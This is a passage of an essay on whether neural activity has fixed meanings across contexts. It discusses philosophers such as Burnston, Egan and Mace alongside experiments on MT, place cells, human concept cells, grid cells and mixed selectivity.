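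Behaviour doesn't settle what neural activity means either. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein imagine a sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch. It moves in the direction of whichever receptors are active, so it behaves the same way in both cases. But if its ancestors tended to find food in well-lit places, and moving towards a touch had no comparable benefit, the receptors are for detecting light and their response to touch is a side effect.

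MT's response to disparity could in principle have been a side effect too. The link with monkeys' depth judgements makes this unlikely only if we assume that one of MT's functions is to help the monkey judge depth. Few people would dispute that, but Burnston defines a part's function by what it contributes to the behaviour of the system it belongs to, not by its evolutionary history. This leaves scientists to decide which behaviour they are explaining.

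### How use narrows down content

Many philosophers connect content with use. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for*, distinguishes several notions of representation that people confuse. Neuroscientists often use the word for activity that varies with something they are interested in, while philosophers and psychologists more often use it for something that plays a certain role, such as carrying information for a user. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, quote Cao's view in another paper that neural representations should connect facts about wiring with the interpreted facts that scientists wanted to explain. The retina's response to pressure, for example, does not help explain how people see.

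According to Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, the theories of Nicholas Shea, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander share roughly the idea that a representation's content is the information it has the function of carrying. For example, the retina carries some information about pressure on the eye, but it doesn't have the function of doing so.

Piccinini accepts a version of this idea and argues that content also depends on the body and its surroundings. A nervous system builds a model of both, uses it to control movement, and corrects it with feedback from the results. The word "burro" means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish because speakers of the two languages use it differently. No speakers use a neuron's activity, so whatever does use it has to be part of the same animal.

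How an animal uses a neural signal doesn't always determine exactly what the signal represents. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether certain signals in a frog's brain represent a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving, since catching the thing benefits the frog equally whichever description is right. Piccinini answers that content only has to be determinate enough for the animal's purposes.

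If content depends on use, the content of a neuron's firing could change when something else begins to use it. Burnston describes an experiment that comes close to this. Canolty and co-workers recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys that sometimes reached for a target and sometimes moved a cursor on a screen through an electrode implanted in the same area. The same neurons contributed to both tasks. Their firing was related to a background rhythm, produced by the combined electrical activity of many nearby cells, in a way that was consistent within each task but differed between them. Burnston concludes that the neurons have a different function in each task. The use of their firing clearly changed, because the experimenters built the device that moved the cursor, but it is less clear from recordings alone whether the rest of the brain uses the change in rhythm to identify the current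 task.

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what a neuron represents. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For*, instead treats talk of representation as a way for scientists to project a model onto the brain.

### Giving the unit a relational content

Someone who wants fixed meanings can try to avoid contextualism by changing what counts as the content or the vehicle. In the simple case of the unit r, Pohl and colleagues suggest saying that its firing means "s and c differ", which is true whenever the unit fires.

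This content explains behaviour well when the animal needs to detect a difference. Suppose an animal hears tone s, expects tone c, and startles whenever the two differ. A later stage can trigger the startle by copying r, and the unit's meaning is the same whichever tone the animal expected.

Suppose the animal approaches whenever s is 1, regardless of c. The later stage then has to combine r with a signal for the context. The relational content still helps explain the approach, because "s and c differ" and "c is 0" together imply that s is 1. But the content of r alone no longer explains it, since the same message leads to approach in one context and not in the other. A contextualist, who says that firing means s = 1 when c is 0 and s = 0 when c is 1, also has to mention the context, so neither explanation is better so far.

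They differ when the brain is wrong about the context. Suppose s and c are both 1, but the brain's context signal is mistakenly 0. The unit r receives this signal and fires because 1 and 0 differ. The later stage combines r's firing with the same mistaken signal and correctly computes that s is 1. The two effects of the mistake cancel, and the animal approaches as it should. But if r's firing means that s and c differ, r misrepresented the world even though it worked correctly.

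One could instead say r compares s with the brain's own context signal. That removes the error, but it makes r's content partly about the brain. The contextualist has a similar problem. In the actual context, where c is 1, r's firing would mean s is 0. To get the right answer, the contextualist has to define the context by the signal the later stage receives. If content depends on use, this is reasonable, and it doesn't require r to represent the brain.

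Relational content is available for r because a short phrase covers all the cases in which it fires. Some theorists have looked for a single computation that MT performs on whatever information it receives. Burnston (2016), in *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, objects that researchers have produced many models of MT, each capturing some of what it does. Two of the modelling papers he discusses concede that their models would need further work to cover anything besides motion. A very general model, in which neurons add up their inputs and adjust the result to the activity around them, might be true of every brain area. But it wouldn't predict how MT responds to depth unless someone added what experimenters already know about those responses.

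### Listing the alternatives

Another way to fix the content is to list the possibilities. For r, the list would be "s is 1 and c is 0, or s is 0 and c is 1". This is the relational content written out in full, so it has the same advantages and problems. Without the context, the list becomes "s is 1 or s is 0", which is always true.

For neuron A in the MT example, a rate of 10 would mean "rightward and far, or leftward and near". That is accurate, but it doesn't explain why a monkey reports that an object is near. An explanation has to specify which alternative applies, so the list of alternatives must include the conditions for each. Burnston describes brain areas with lists of this kind, which tie each function to the contexts in which the area performs it. A defender of fixed meanings who adopts such a list can say that it never changes, just as the standing meaning of "I" doesn't. But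 the contextualist claims only that what the activity represents on a given occasion depends on the context, and that is still true.

The list may also never be complete. The one for MT began with motion, then gained distance, and later tilt and slant. Burnston expects such lists to stay open-ended as experimenters try new conditions. With 20 yes-or-no features that might matter, there are 2²⁰ possible contexts, or slightly over a million.

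The list needn't have a million entries, though. MT represents depth in both moving and stationary objects, so one entry covers both. Even when every feature matters, a short rule can cover every context. Suppose a unit fires when an odd number of s and the 20 context features are 1. Its firing then means that s is 1 if an even number of the context features are 1, and that s is 0 otherwise. The length of the list therefore depends on how regular it is. If each context needed its own entry, with no rule connecting them, the list would be like Zadrozny's lookup tables. It would fit everything already observed but predict nothing about untested contexts.

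### Enlarging the vehicle

The remaining option is to keep s as the content and expand the vehicle to include both r and the context signal. Since r and c together always determine s, each state of this larger vehicle can have a fixed content.

The added part can be timing rather than another neuron. Burnston discusses an abstract example from Watrous and co-workers in which some cells fire at the same rate for light and dark stimuli, so the rate alone is ambiguous. But the cells fire at the peak of a background rhythm for dark stimuli and at the trough for light ones. If the vehicle is the firing together with its timing, the ambiguity disappears.

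This option succeeds if later stages use r and c together. If they do, I think it is the best of the three, because the content is about the stimulus and explains the approach directly. But r then no longer represents anything about s by itself, so the parts with fixed meanings are larger than the ones the experimenter recorded. These parts can also overlap and, unlike words in a sentence, restrict one another. If c changes the meaning of 50 units at once, it belongs to 50 vehicles, and the brain can't use one of them in context 0 while it uses another in context 1.

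The vehicle may have to keep growing. Let d be a further feature of the context that is independent of s and c and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The vehicle can leave d out if, once r and c are known, d adds nothing about s:

I(s; d | r, c) = 0.

If r fires exactly when s and c differ, whatever d is, this condition holds, because r and c together determine s. But if r fires when an odd number of s, c and d are 1, r and c give no information about s without d, and with d they determine it completely. The vehicle must then include d, and perhaps other features too. At the extreme, the vehicle is the state of the entire brain, which may never occur twice. Each state could still have a fixed meaning, but the assignment would have no reusable parts.

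Philosophers have had much the same argument about mechanisms. Megan Delehanty proposed that when something outside a mechanism affects what it does, scientists should add the outside influence to the mechanism. Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love objected that this explains a different mechanism from the original one, and that the additions might never end. Burnston replies to the first objection that no mechanism stays the same across contexts, so scientists should look for the one at work in the context they are studying. He accepts that endless additions are a real worry, but says only experiments can settle the question for a given system.

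Burnston suggests two ways a brain might keep the additions from going on forever. Periods when the background rhythm is weak might end one arrangement and prepare the motor cortex for the next task. A slowly changing network of highly connected areas might select which smaller network is active. He says both ideas need more work. Experiments have shown that rhythms can affect behaviour. When Polania and co-workers used electrical stimulation to force the rhythms of two brain regions out of step, people became worse at choosing between options of different value. This supports the idea that timing is part of what the brain uses, but it doesn't establish how much else a vehicle would have to include.

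### Whether contextualism predicts anything

Critics also worry that contextualism makes no predictions. If a neuron can mean something new in any new context, its meaning in old contexts doesn't seem to help predict its meaning in the next one. And whenever a prediction fails, the contextualist can say that the context must have changed.

Burnston answers that scientists should start from what he calls a minimal hypothesis, which is that an area keeps its known functions in a new context. They should add another function only after trying to explain the results without one. Research on colour in MT followed this course. Neuroscientists once thought MT was insensitive to colour, but anatomical and behavioural evidence gave Dobkins and Albright reason to doubt this. They first tested MT with moving stripes of different colours. The neurons responded, but Dobkins and Albright could explain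 this as a response to the borders between the stripes, whatever their colours, so they could keep the old account.

They then worked with Stoner on a display that ruled out that explanation. Two overlapping sets of stripes can look like separate patterns sliding across each other or like a single plaid moving in another direction. The colours could determine which it was when the borders didn't, and MT's responses shifted towards the motion of the plaid. MT was still representing motion, so this added a specific condition under which colour affects which motion MT represents, not a new kind of content.

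The minimal hypothesis can be tested, but it predicts only that nothing will change. When it fails, scientists can't use it to predict what the new function will be. It can also make them too cautious. Maunsell and Van Essen were defending a minimal hypothesis when they explained away the responses to disparity in 1983, and the experiment that varied depth and motion separately came 15 years later.

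Burnston admits that he has no complete account of how to count contexts. He relies on the features that perceptual scientists already study, such as colour, motion and depth, and on anatomical and behavioural evidence about which combinations are worth testing. This answers the charge that contextualists can invent a new context after every failure, provided they identify the context by something other than the neuron's response. For example, if an experimenter says that MT represents depth when objects are stationary, anyone can check whether an object is stationary without recording from MT, and then test the claim on new objects.

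## The case that scientists assign the meanings

Burnston argues that content depends on context, but the context is a fact about the animal and its surroundings, regardless of what scientists are studying. The philosopher Frances Egan thinks content also depends on what scientists want to explain. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2018), she argues that vehicles are real and cause behaviour, but that their contents belong to a description scientists add to make the causes easier to understand.

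### Content as a gloss

Egan's simplest example is a machine that adds. If we match its physical states to numbers, the states for 2 and 3, for example, always cause the state for 5. We need two mappings to describe this. One identifies the vehicles by picking out the physical differences that matter, and the other gives the vehicles contents by assigning numbers to them. Only the vehicles affect what the machine does, so it would do the same thing if nobody had assigned the numbers.

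Egan divides an account of a brain into a theory proper and a gloss. The theory proper covers the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and how those structures vary with things in the animal's normal environment. Egan thinks this is enough to explain why the animal succeeds at a task and sometimes fails. A scientist who adds that a structure represents an edge or a face is giving a gloss, which connects the theory to the ability the scientist set out to explain.

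Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, opposes this view but gives a clear illustration of it. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a part of the brain involved in recognising faces, varies with the presence of faces. It also varies with the presence of face-like shapes, and of two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, a scientist says "face" because readers are interested in face recognition. The choice affects which responses count as errors. Suppose the area responds to all three of these images:

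| Image | If the content is "face" | If it is "face-like shape" | If it is "two dots above a curved line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face from the front | correct | correct | correct |
| A face in profile | correct | correct | error |
| A drawing of two dots above a curved line | error | correct | correct |

The recordings and the wiring are the same in every column. In comments on her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan similarly says that a scientist might choose "fly" as the meaning of the disputed signals in a frog's brain when explaining the frog's place in its environment, "food" when explaining how the frog survives, and "small dark moving thing" when explaining how the mechanism for catching prey works.

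Philosophers have tried to settle such cases by appealing to causes, evolutionary functions or structural similarity. Egan objects that each of these leaves several candidate meanings. Even a theory that favoured flies over food would still have to rule out "undetached fly part", since whatever detects a fly also detects the parts attached to it. Scientists never consider that meaning, but Egan thinks this is only because they write in ordinary language, which has a word for flies.

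William Bechtel objects that neuroscientists do treat contents as discoveries. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place, and Bechtel says the goal of research on them is to find out what they represent. Egan replies that the achievement was to find out when the cells fire and how their firing guides the rat, and that saying they represent places adds nothing to this. The reply is plausible, but it makes Egan's view less radical than it sounds. The relation between the cells and places is already in the theory proper, so scientists use the gloss mainly to choose which of several things that vary together the cells represent, and to sort responses into correct ones and errors.

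### One state with several contents

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They begin with two neurons whose firing rates depend on two features of the world, X and Y:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y and n₂ = ½X − ½Y.

As with neurons A and B in the MT example, finding the value of either feature requires both rates, because X = n₁ + n₂ and Y = n₁ − n₂.

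Their real example is an experiment by Mante and co-workers in which monkeys watched red and green dots, some of them moving left or right together. A cue told the monkey whether to report the motion or the colour. Most of the neurons that the researchers recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to more than one variable. Across the whole population, though, activity varied with motion along one coding direction and with colour along another, roughly at right angles to the first. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that one population state represented both. Their argument then runs as follows:

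1. Neuroscientists credit a single population state with several distinct contents, such as colour and motion.
2. Representation is exclusive, in that to represent X is to represent only X.
3. A state can therefore represent both X and Y only if it represents X relative to one thing and Y relative to another.
4. Nature may supply both of these things, but it doesn't single out either one.
5. Scientists have to single them out, so the contents depend partly on scientists.

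In the second step, Hacohen and Vishne argue that a neural state has only one content, even though a photograph can show both a dog and a cat. They reason that a state's content determines whether it is right or wrong in every situation. If the animal sees a green object moving left, a state that represents "red or moving left" is correct, but a state that represents "red" is wrong. A state with both contents would be both right and wrong about the same object.

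Hacohen and Vishne compare representation to legal marriage because both are exclusive. A person can be married to X under one country's law and to Y under another's, but could not be married to both if the countries merged. In a brain, two evolutionary functions or two later stages of processing might correspond to the two countries. Hacohen and Vishne accept that these can be natural facts, but they object that both exist in nature at once, and that only an outside observer can consider one without the other.

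An opponent should deny the fourth step. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track. Both are true at once, and the first is true whether or not anyone attends to the seat. Similarly, suppose one later stage adds n₁ and n₂ to guide a response to X, while another subtracts one from the other to guide a response to Y. The state then represents X for the first stage and Y for the second, even if no scientist ever studies that brain. Merging the countries would create a new legal system, but being in the same brain doesn't by itself merge the two stages.

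The first step is also open to doubt. Hacohen and Vishne treat the population as one vehicle because none of its neurons carries colour or motion alone. But a flag can signal one thing by its height on the pole and another by its colour, and we would naturally count these as two signals. A population's positions along two coding directions can also vary independently. Hacohen and Vishne themselves say that a population can misrepresent one feature while representing another correctly, which is easier to understand if there are two vehicles. However, this objection needs evidence that later stages read the two directions separately, whereas the objection to the fourth step holds regardless of how we count the vehicles.

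### Whether two patterns are the same

Egan compares vehicles to genes. Biologists group different stretches of chemistry by the proteins they help produce, and these groups are still real. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, doubts that neuroscientists have done the same for vehicles yet.

Scientists usually take something to be real if they can find it again at other times, with other tools and in other laboratories, since an error in one method is unlikely to recur in all of them. To find a pattern of activity again, they need to know what makes two patterns the same, and Mace argues that neuroscience has no agreed measure of this. Suppose a neuron fires 10, 20 and 80 milliseconds after a stimulus on the first trial, and at 40, 50 and 60 milliseconds on the second. On the third, it fires at 10, 20, 80 and 90 milliseconds. The first trial matches the second if the rate of firing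 is what matters, but it is much closer to the third if the timing matters.

Larger vehicles have the same problem. Researchers can alter an animal's genes so that active neurons glow green, then treat the glowing group as the vehicle of a memory. But they don't know whether a group must have the same arrangement, have the same connections or send signals to the same places to count as the same vehicle. They can't require every detail to match, because connections differ between brains and change within one brain. Over days or weeks, even the neurons that respond to a given thing can change.

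Researchers leave out detail when they smooth the record of a neuron's firing, average across electrodes or animals, or measure what percentage of neurons in a region are active. Mace accepts that this is good scientific practice. But it can combine patterns that the brain treats differently, or remove details that the brain uses, so finding an averaged pattern twice doesn't show that it is one of the brain's own vehicles. Activating some neurons and watching what the animal does doesn't show this either, because the intervention changes many things at once.

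Mace, in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, adds that researchers may have several rival candidates for where a memory is located. Some models place it in molecules, others in synapses (the junctions between neurons) and others in groups of neurons. A researcher who identifies a group by its percentage of active cells can find it again, but hasn't ruled out that the memory is in the molecules or synapses inside it.

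Mace thinks these problems favour pragmatism about vehicles, but also describes them as gaps in knowledge, which is a reason to resist that conclusion. If later stages respond to a neuron's rate and ignore its timing, the first two trials contain the same vehicle for those stages, whether or not anyone knows it. Mace says something close to this in reply to a reader, describing neural representations as having properties that a later area is sensitive to. That gives a standard for sameness, although it is very hard to apply. The lack of an agreed measure is therefore a good reason to distrust many of the vehicles neuroscientists have proposed, but not to think that vehicles exist only once scientists define them.

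### Finding vehicles through their contents

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that Egan can't be a realist about vehicles while treating content as a gloss. To find a vehicle, experimenters look for activity that varies with something they take to be its content, such as a feature of a stimulus. They then revise the content and the vehicle together. They might start with one cell's firing rate and end up with the timing of spikes across a population. Mace and Roskies argue that content belongs inside the theory because scientists identify vehicles this way. They suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist or a realist about both.

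In the Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that experimenters need a variable to look for, but says it is only one of the things that determine content. The relation between the variable and the neural activity is part of the theory proper. She also agrees that a provisional content can guide research, but it doesn't follow that content is essential to the cells being studied. For example, a scientist may guess that cells in V1 represent edges, use the guess to find the cells, and then revise it after learning exactly what makes them fire.

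Egan is right about this. A prospector may find gold by looking for a certain plant, but the plant isn't part of what makes the metal gold. Mace and Roskies concede that a finished theory might describe the tissue in purely causal terms. They reply that this would ignore how scientists actually build theories, but that challenges Egan's account of scientific practice, not the reality of the vehicles.

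Scientists' interests can still affect which vehicles they name. In the experiment with coloured dots, a researcher interested in motion would group together all the states with the same position along the motion direction, whatever the colour. A researcher interested in colour would group the same states differently. The two would report different vehicles, but both groupings could be real, because that depends on whether anything in the brain responds to them, and later stages might respond to each.

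### What the brain can decode

Heemskerk defends realism about content by arguing that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face cells in macaques meets Egan's own two conditions for it. The first is that a theory must distinguish neural states partly by their contents. The second is that a natural relation must fix those contents, rather than the scientist's convenience.

Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. They found that a face cell multiplies these numbers by its own set of 50 weights and adds the results. Cells in regions ML and MF mostly carried shape, while cells in region AM mostly carried appearance. In a simplified version with one number of each kind, a face might have shape 3 and appearance 5. A cell with weights (1, 0) gives 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3, and a cell with weights (0, 1) gives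 5. Heemskerk argues that both cells compute the same function, so Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by content. Even if different weights make different functions, no one could tell from the weights alone that the first number measures shape.

Egan can answer this because her theory proper already includes what neural activity varies with. She can say that one cell's firing varies with shape and the other's with appearance, without calling either one a content. Heemskerk replies that this relation is too loose, since firing that varies with faces will also tend to vary with hands, which often occur with faces but play no part in recognising them. Content is narrower, because it depends on what the system can detect and on what later stages can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but later neurons respond to any rate above 50 as they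 do to 50. An experimenter could use the neuron's firing to tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain couldn't.

This constrains content regardless of what readers find interesting. But the limits on later neurons are causal facts too, so Egan could include them in the theory proper. Heemskerk tries to show that content matters by imagining a world where faces give off distinctive sounds instead of having distinctive shapes, and the same cells carry the sounds. Face recognition would then either fail or work differently. But the inputs and the processing change along with the content, so Egan can attribute the difference to those changes.

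The study also provides too little evidence about decoding to support the argument. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers could reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells, and proposed that the brain decodes faces in the same way. Heemskerk accepts that this proposal needs testing, which is reasonable because Grootswagers and co-workers found that only part of the information researchers could decode from brain activity was related to behaviour.

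Heemskerk also concedes that any talk of these cells as representing faces is a gloss, because Chang and Tsao gave "shape" a technical definition but left "face" undefined. The two philosophers therefore agree about the kind of label most common in popular accounts of such research, but disagree about whether narrower labels, such as the technical one for shape, explain anything that the causal facts leave out.

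### Context and purpose

Even if neurons respond to different things in different contexts, it doesn't follow that scientists must decide what the neurons' activity means. The unit r, for example, fires when s and c differ. Two scientists with different aims can agree on which value of s goes with its firing in each context, because that depends only on the unit's wiring and the value of c. In their fourth step, Hacohen and Vishne argue that because content is relative to context, it depends on an observer, and this argument fails for the same reason.

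A stable response does not remove the choice that Egan describes. If a cell in the frog responds to small dark moving things in every context, a scientist can still say that it represents flies, food, or small dark moving things. So meaning could depend on the scientist's purpose without depending on context, or the reverse.

Scientists' aims affect what they learn about context, because an experimenter who never varies c can't discover that r depends on it. But once both s and c vary, the recordings show whether the relation between r and s changes with c, whatever the experimenter hoped to find.

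Neurons that change their responses between tasks therefore aren't evidence for Egan over Burnston. Better evidence for Egan would be a case in which several descriptions fit all the facts about how an animal uses a response but differ on which responses are errors. The frog may be such a case, because its cell fires at a moving pellet as well as at a fly, and firing at the pellet is a mistake under only some of the descriptions. But Egan doesn't think scientists can assign whatever content they like. She says nobody could justify interpreting a system's states as representing share prices unless those states tracked the market.

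## Whether neurons and populations keep their meaning across contexts

People who disagree about whether a frog's cell represents flies or food can still agree about what makes the cell fire. Experiments can test whether neurons keep responding to the same things when the context changes. Most of the relevant experiments concern the hippocampus, a region deep inside the brain that is important for memory and navigation, and the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front that helps animals follow rules and choose actions.

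### Place cells

A rat's place cells can change where they fire when the rat moves to a different room. A cell may fire in an unrelated place or not at all, and two cells that fired side by side in the first room may fire far apart in the second. Neuroscientists call this remapping. This is the ambiguous kind of context-dependence, because the same firing may occur near the door in one room and near the window in another.

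The activity of many place cells together can be unambiguous even when a single cell's activity isn't. Suppose cells 1 and 2 fire by the door of room A, while cells 1 and 3 fire by the window of room B. Cell 1 fires in two places, but each pair fires together in only one, so each pair can have a fixed meaning. Still, no cell or pair stands for "by the door" in every room, so the rat can't apply what it learns about one door to another just by reusing the same neurons.

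Place cells can be stable within a context that the animal remembers. *Experience‐Dependent Reorganization of Hippocampal CA3 Neuronal Ensembles Associates With Memory Generalization* cites work by Miranda and co-workers on CA3, part of the hippocampus. When rats remembered which objects belonged to a context, their place cells fired in much the same places during the test as during training. This fits Burnston's contextualism.

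Hippocampal neurons can also remap when the animal stays in the same box and only the task changes. Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained mice to poke their noses into ports on a wall. A mouse poked one port to start a trial and then chose between two others, A and B, one of which gave a reward more often. From time to time the reward rates of A and B reversed. After several reversals, the mouse moved on to a new problem with the same rules but a different arrangement of ports. In each recording session, port A stayed where it was, port B moved, and one port that started trials in one problem served as a choice in another. This let the researchers tell whether a neuron responded to a location or to a stage of the task.

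They recorded 345 neurons in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, and 556 in the medial prefrontal cortex of other mice. Some CA1 neurons fired at the same port whatever its role. Others remapped, such as one that fired at a port when the mouse used it to start a trial, but not when the port was a choice or when the mouse visited it during a problem that didn't involve it. Prefrontal neurons were more likely to keep their role, such as firing at the start port wherever that was. Activity in both areas distinguished the same events within each problem, but in the hippocampus different neurons did so from one problem to the next.

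### Cells for people and places

Human hippocampal neurons seem to behave differently. Researchers can record single neurons in patients with epilepsy, using electrodes that surgeons implant in the brain to find where seizures begin. Some of these neurons are concept cells, which fire for a particular person or thing across many pictures.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether a neuron's response to a person changes with the story in which the person appears. They recorded 737 units, each a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals couldn't be separated, from the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients. They showed each patient more than 100 pictures of familiar people and places, chose two that made some of the neurons fire, and wrote two short stories about each. In one, the patient is travelling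 at Christmas, visits the Iguazu waterfalls and meets the actor Jackie Chan, who likes the patient's shirt. In the other, Chan appears at a different time and place and does something else. The patients went through the stories 10 to 15 times, recalling them aloud after each round.

While the patients were learning the stories, 33 units responded more strongly to one of the two people or places than to the other. Only one of the 33 also responded differently to the two stories about its preferred person or place. Rey and colleagues could analyse recall for 22 of these units. None distinguished the stories, although six no longer clearly distinguished the people either. Because poor data can hide a real difference, the researchers also tested whether the responses to the two stories were similar enough to count as equivalent. They were in at least 95 per cent of the cases without a significant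 difference. None of the other 704 units responded to only one of the stories during learning, as a neuron for "Chan at the waterfall" would.

A decoder that used every unit recorded in a session identified the person or place 84 per cent of the time and the story 46 per cent of the time, when chance was 50 per cent for both. But the "first" story about Chan had nothing in common with the "first" story about somebody else, so choosing among all four stories is a fairer test. A decoder given that task was right 39 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. Identifying the person or place 84 per cent of the time and guessing the story would give 42 per cent, so this result is no evidence that the decoder could tell the stories apart either.

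Rey and colleagues suggest that the memory of meeting Chan at the waterfalls consists of the cells for Chan and the cells for the waterfalls firing together. Those cells would then be parts with fixed contents, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) found that cells selective for a noun became active again when the patient read a pronoun referring to the same thing.

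The way Rey and colleagues chose the people in the stories may have favoured this result. They picked pictures that made neurons fire when no story was present, so a cell that responded to Chan only in certain settings would rarely have led them to choose him. Their check of the other 704 units would catch such a cell only if one of the two stories provided the right setting. The contexts were also alike in many ways. The patient stayed in the same hospital, did the same task and saw the same photograph of Chan in both stories, whereas a rat that changes rooms is surrounded by different walls and landmarks. The patients recalled the stories without seeing the photograph, so it can't be the whole explanation. But everyone in the stories was already familiar to them, and neurons might respond differently to new acquaintances.

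Thirty-three units is also a small sample. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Patients were given a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", and then compared two pictures on that basis. Of the 597 neurons that distinguished the pictures, 73, or 12 per cent, also responded differently depending on the question. If 12 per cent of concept cells change with context, a sample of 33 would contain one or none about 8 per cent of the time. Bausch and colleagues also showed each picture with each question about 30 times, so they could detect smaller changes.

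A change in firing isn't always a change in content, though. One of these neurons responded only to a picture of a hamburger, and responded more when the question was which thing the patient had last seen in real life. Its firing could mean "hamburger" throughout. Only 50 of the 3,109 neurons, under 2 per cent, responded to particular combinations of picture and question, though chance would produce only about three. One of them responded to a train when the question was which image was brighter. In all, 200 neurons distinguished the questions, including the 73 that also distinguished the pictures. The other 127 showed no overall preference among the pictures.

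Bausch and colleagues found signs of how the brain might connect a picture with a question. After the experiment had paired pictures with questions, the firing of picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus, predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. Their results qualify those of Rey and colleagues without overturning them, since most human neurons that responded to a picture kept doing so across contexts in both experiments, but a minority were sensitive to the task.

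### Grid cells

The entorhinal cortex also contains grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places. When an animal enters a new room, these places may shift and rotate, but those of neighbouring cells shift and rotate together. For example, suppose cell A fires at 0, 40 and 80 centimetres along one wall, and cell B at 10, 50 and 90. In the next room, A might fire at 25 and 65 centimetres and B at 35 and 75. Both cells now fire at different places, but B still fires 10 centimetres further along than A.

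Place cells lose many such relations when they remap, so Samborska and colleagues contrast the two and suggest that the cortex may hold a general structure, which the hippocampus ties to the details of each situation. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* reports something similar for knowledge that isn't about rooms. People learned the positions of objects on two graphs, then saw an object from one graph followed by an object from the other. The response in the medial prefrontal cortex depended on how close the two positions were in the graphs' shared structure, regardless of which objects occupied them.

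Grid cells are a good example of Churchland's idea that relations between patterns can last while the patterns change what they respond to. They give less support to the idea of fixed contents, since a cell's firing can't mean "40 centimetres along the wall" in every room. It could help to represent a distance travelled, but only together with other cells, because one cell fires the same way at 0, 40 and 80 centimetres.

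### Mixed selectivity

Neurons that respond to only one variable are often hard to find in the prefrontal cortex. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) reports that such neurons were rare among those recorded in monkeys. Most neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning that their firing depended on several variables, such as the task and the expected reward.

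The variables can combine in two ways. In linear mixed selectivity their effects add up, as motion and depth did in the MT example. In nonlinear mixed selectivity, the effect of one variable depends on another, as with the unit r, which fires exactly when s and c differ. Rigotti and co-workers drew attention to the nonlinear kind in the prefrontal cortex in 2013, and it has an advantage for later stages that can only weigh their inputs and add them up. Such a stage can't compute whether s and c differ from separate copies of s and c, whatever weights it uses. But if another neuron fires only when s and c are both 1, the later stage can compute

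s + c − 2 × (s and c),

which is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. By mixing variables in many nonlinear ways, a population makes many such responses available.

A population of mixed neurons might still have stable parts. As with the tensor product, a direction in the space of activity patterns can represent one variable even if no single neuron does. That direction would be a stable part if it stayed the same when the other variables changed.

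### Two tests for a stable direction

Bernardi and colleagues used two tests for this. In the first, they trained a decoder under some conditions and tested it under conditions left out of training. They call its accuracy in this test cross-condition generalization performance. Suppose two neurons respond to the context, 1 or 2, and to whether the animal gets a reward. Each pair of numbers gives the firing rates of the two neurons in one of two possible codes.

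| Condition | Code P | Code Q |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1, no reward | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |
| Context 2, no reward | (8, 4) | (8, 4) |
| Context 1, reward | (4, 12) | (4, 12) |
| Context 2, reward | (10, 10) | (6, 18) |

A decoder trained only on trials without a reward would draw its boundary midway between (2, 6) and (8, 4). It would compute 3n₁ − n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the two firing rates, and report context 2 if the result was above 10. Without a reward, the result is 0 in context 1 and 20 in context 2. With a reward, code P gives the same results, so the decoder is right in both contexts. Code Q gives 0 in both contexts, so the decoder always reports context 1 and is right half the time.

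Code Q still carries the context on every trial. A decoder trained on all four conditions could classify a trial as context 2 whenever the first neuron's rate was above 5, without error. So an ordinary decoder can identify the context even if the population has no stable direction for context.

The second test measures directly whether the coding directions are parallel. The coding direction for context is the change in activity from context 1 to context 2. Without a reward it is (8 − 2, 4 − 6) = (6, −2) in both codes. With a reward it is (6, −2) in code P and (2, 6) in code Q. The cosine of the angle between two directions d and d′ is

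cos θ = (d · d′) / (|d| |d′|),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and |d| is the length of d. For code P the cosine is (36 + 4)/40 = 1, so the directions are parallel. For code Q it is (12 − 12)/40 = 0, so they are at right angles. If the two rewarded patterns in code P changed places, the cosine would be −1, and the decoder trained without rewards would be wrong every time.

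A direction can stay the same while the separation along it grows. If a reward doubled the difference between the contexts in code P, from (6, −2) to (12, −4), the old decoder would still work. Wisniewski (2018), in *Context-Dependence and Context-Invariance in the Neural Coding of Intentional Action*, criticizes brain-imaging researchers for often measuring only the separation. Of the 11 imaging studies of intentions that he lists, six tested whether a decoder transferred between contexts, and five found that it did in at least some brain areas. The areas varied, and two studies that compared switching tasks with repeating them disagreed. He also warns that a decoder may fail to transfer only because the data are too noisy.

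### A context the monkeys had to infer

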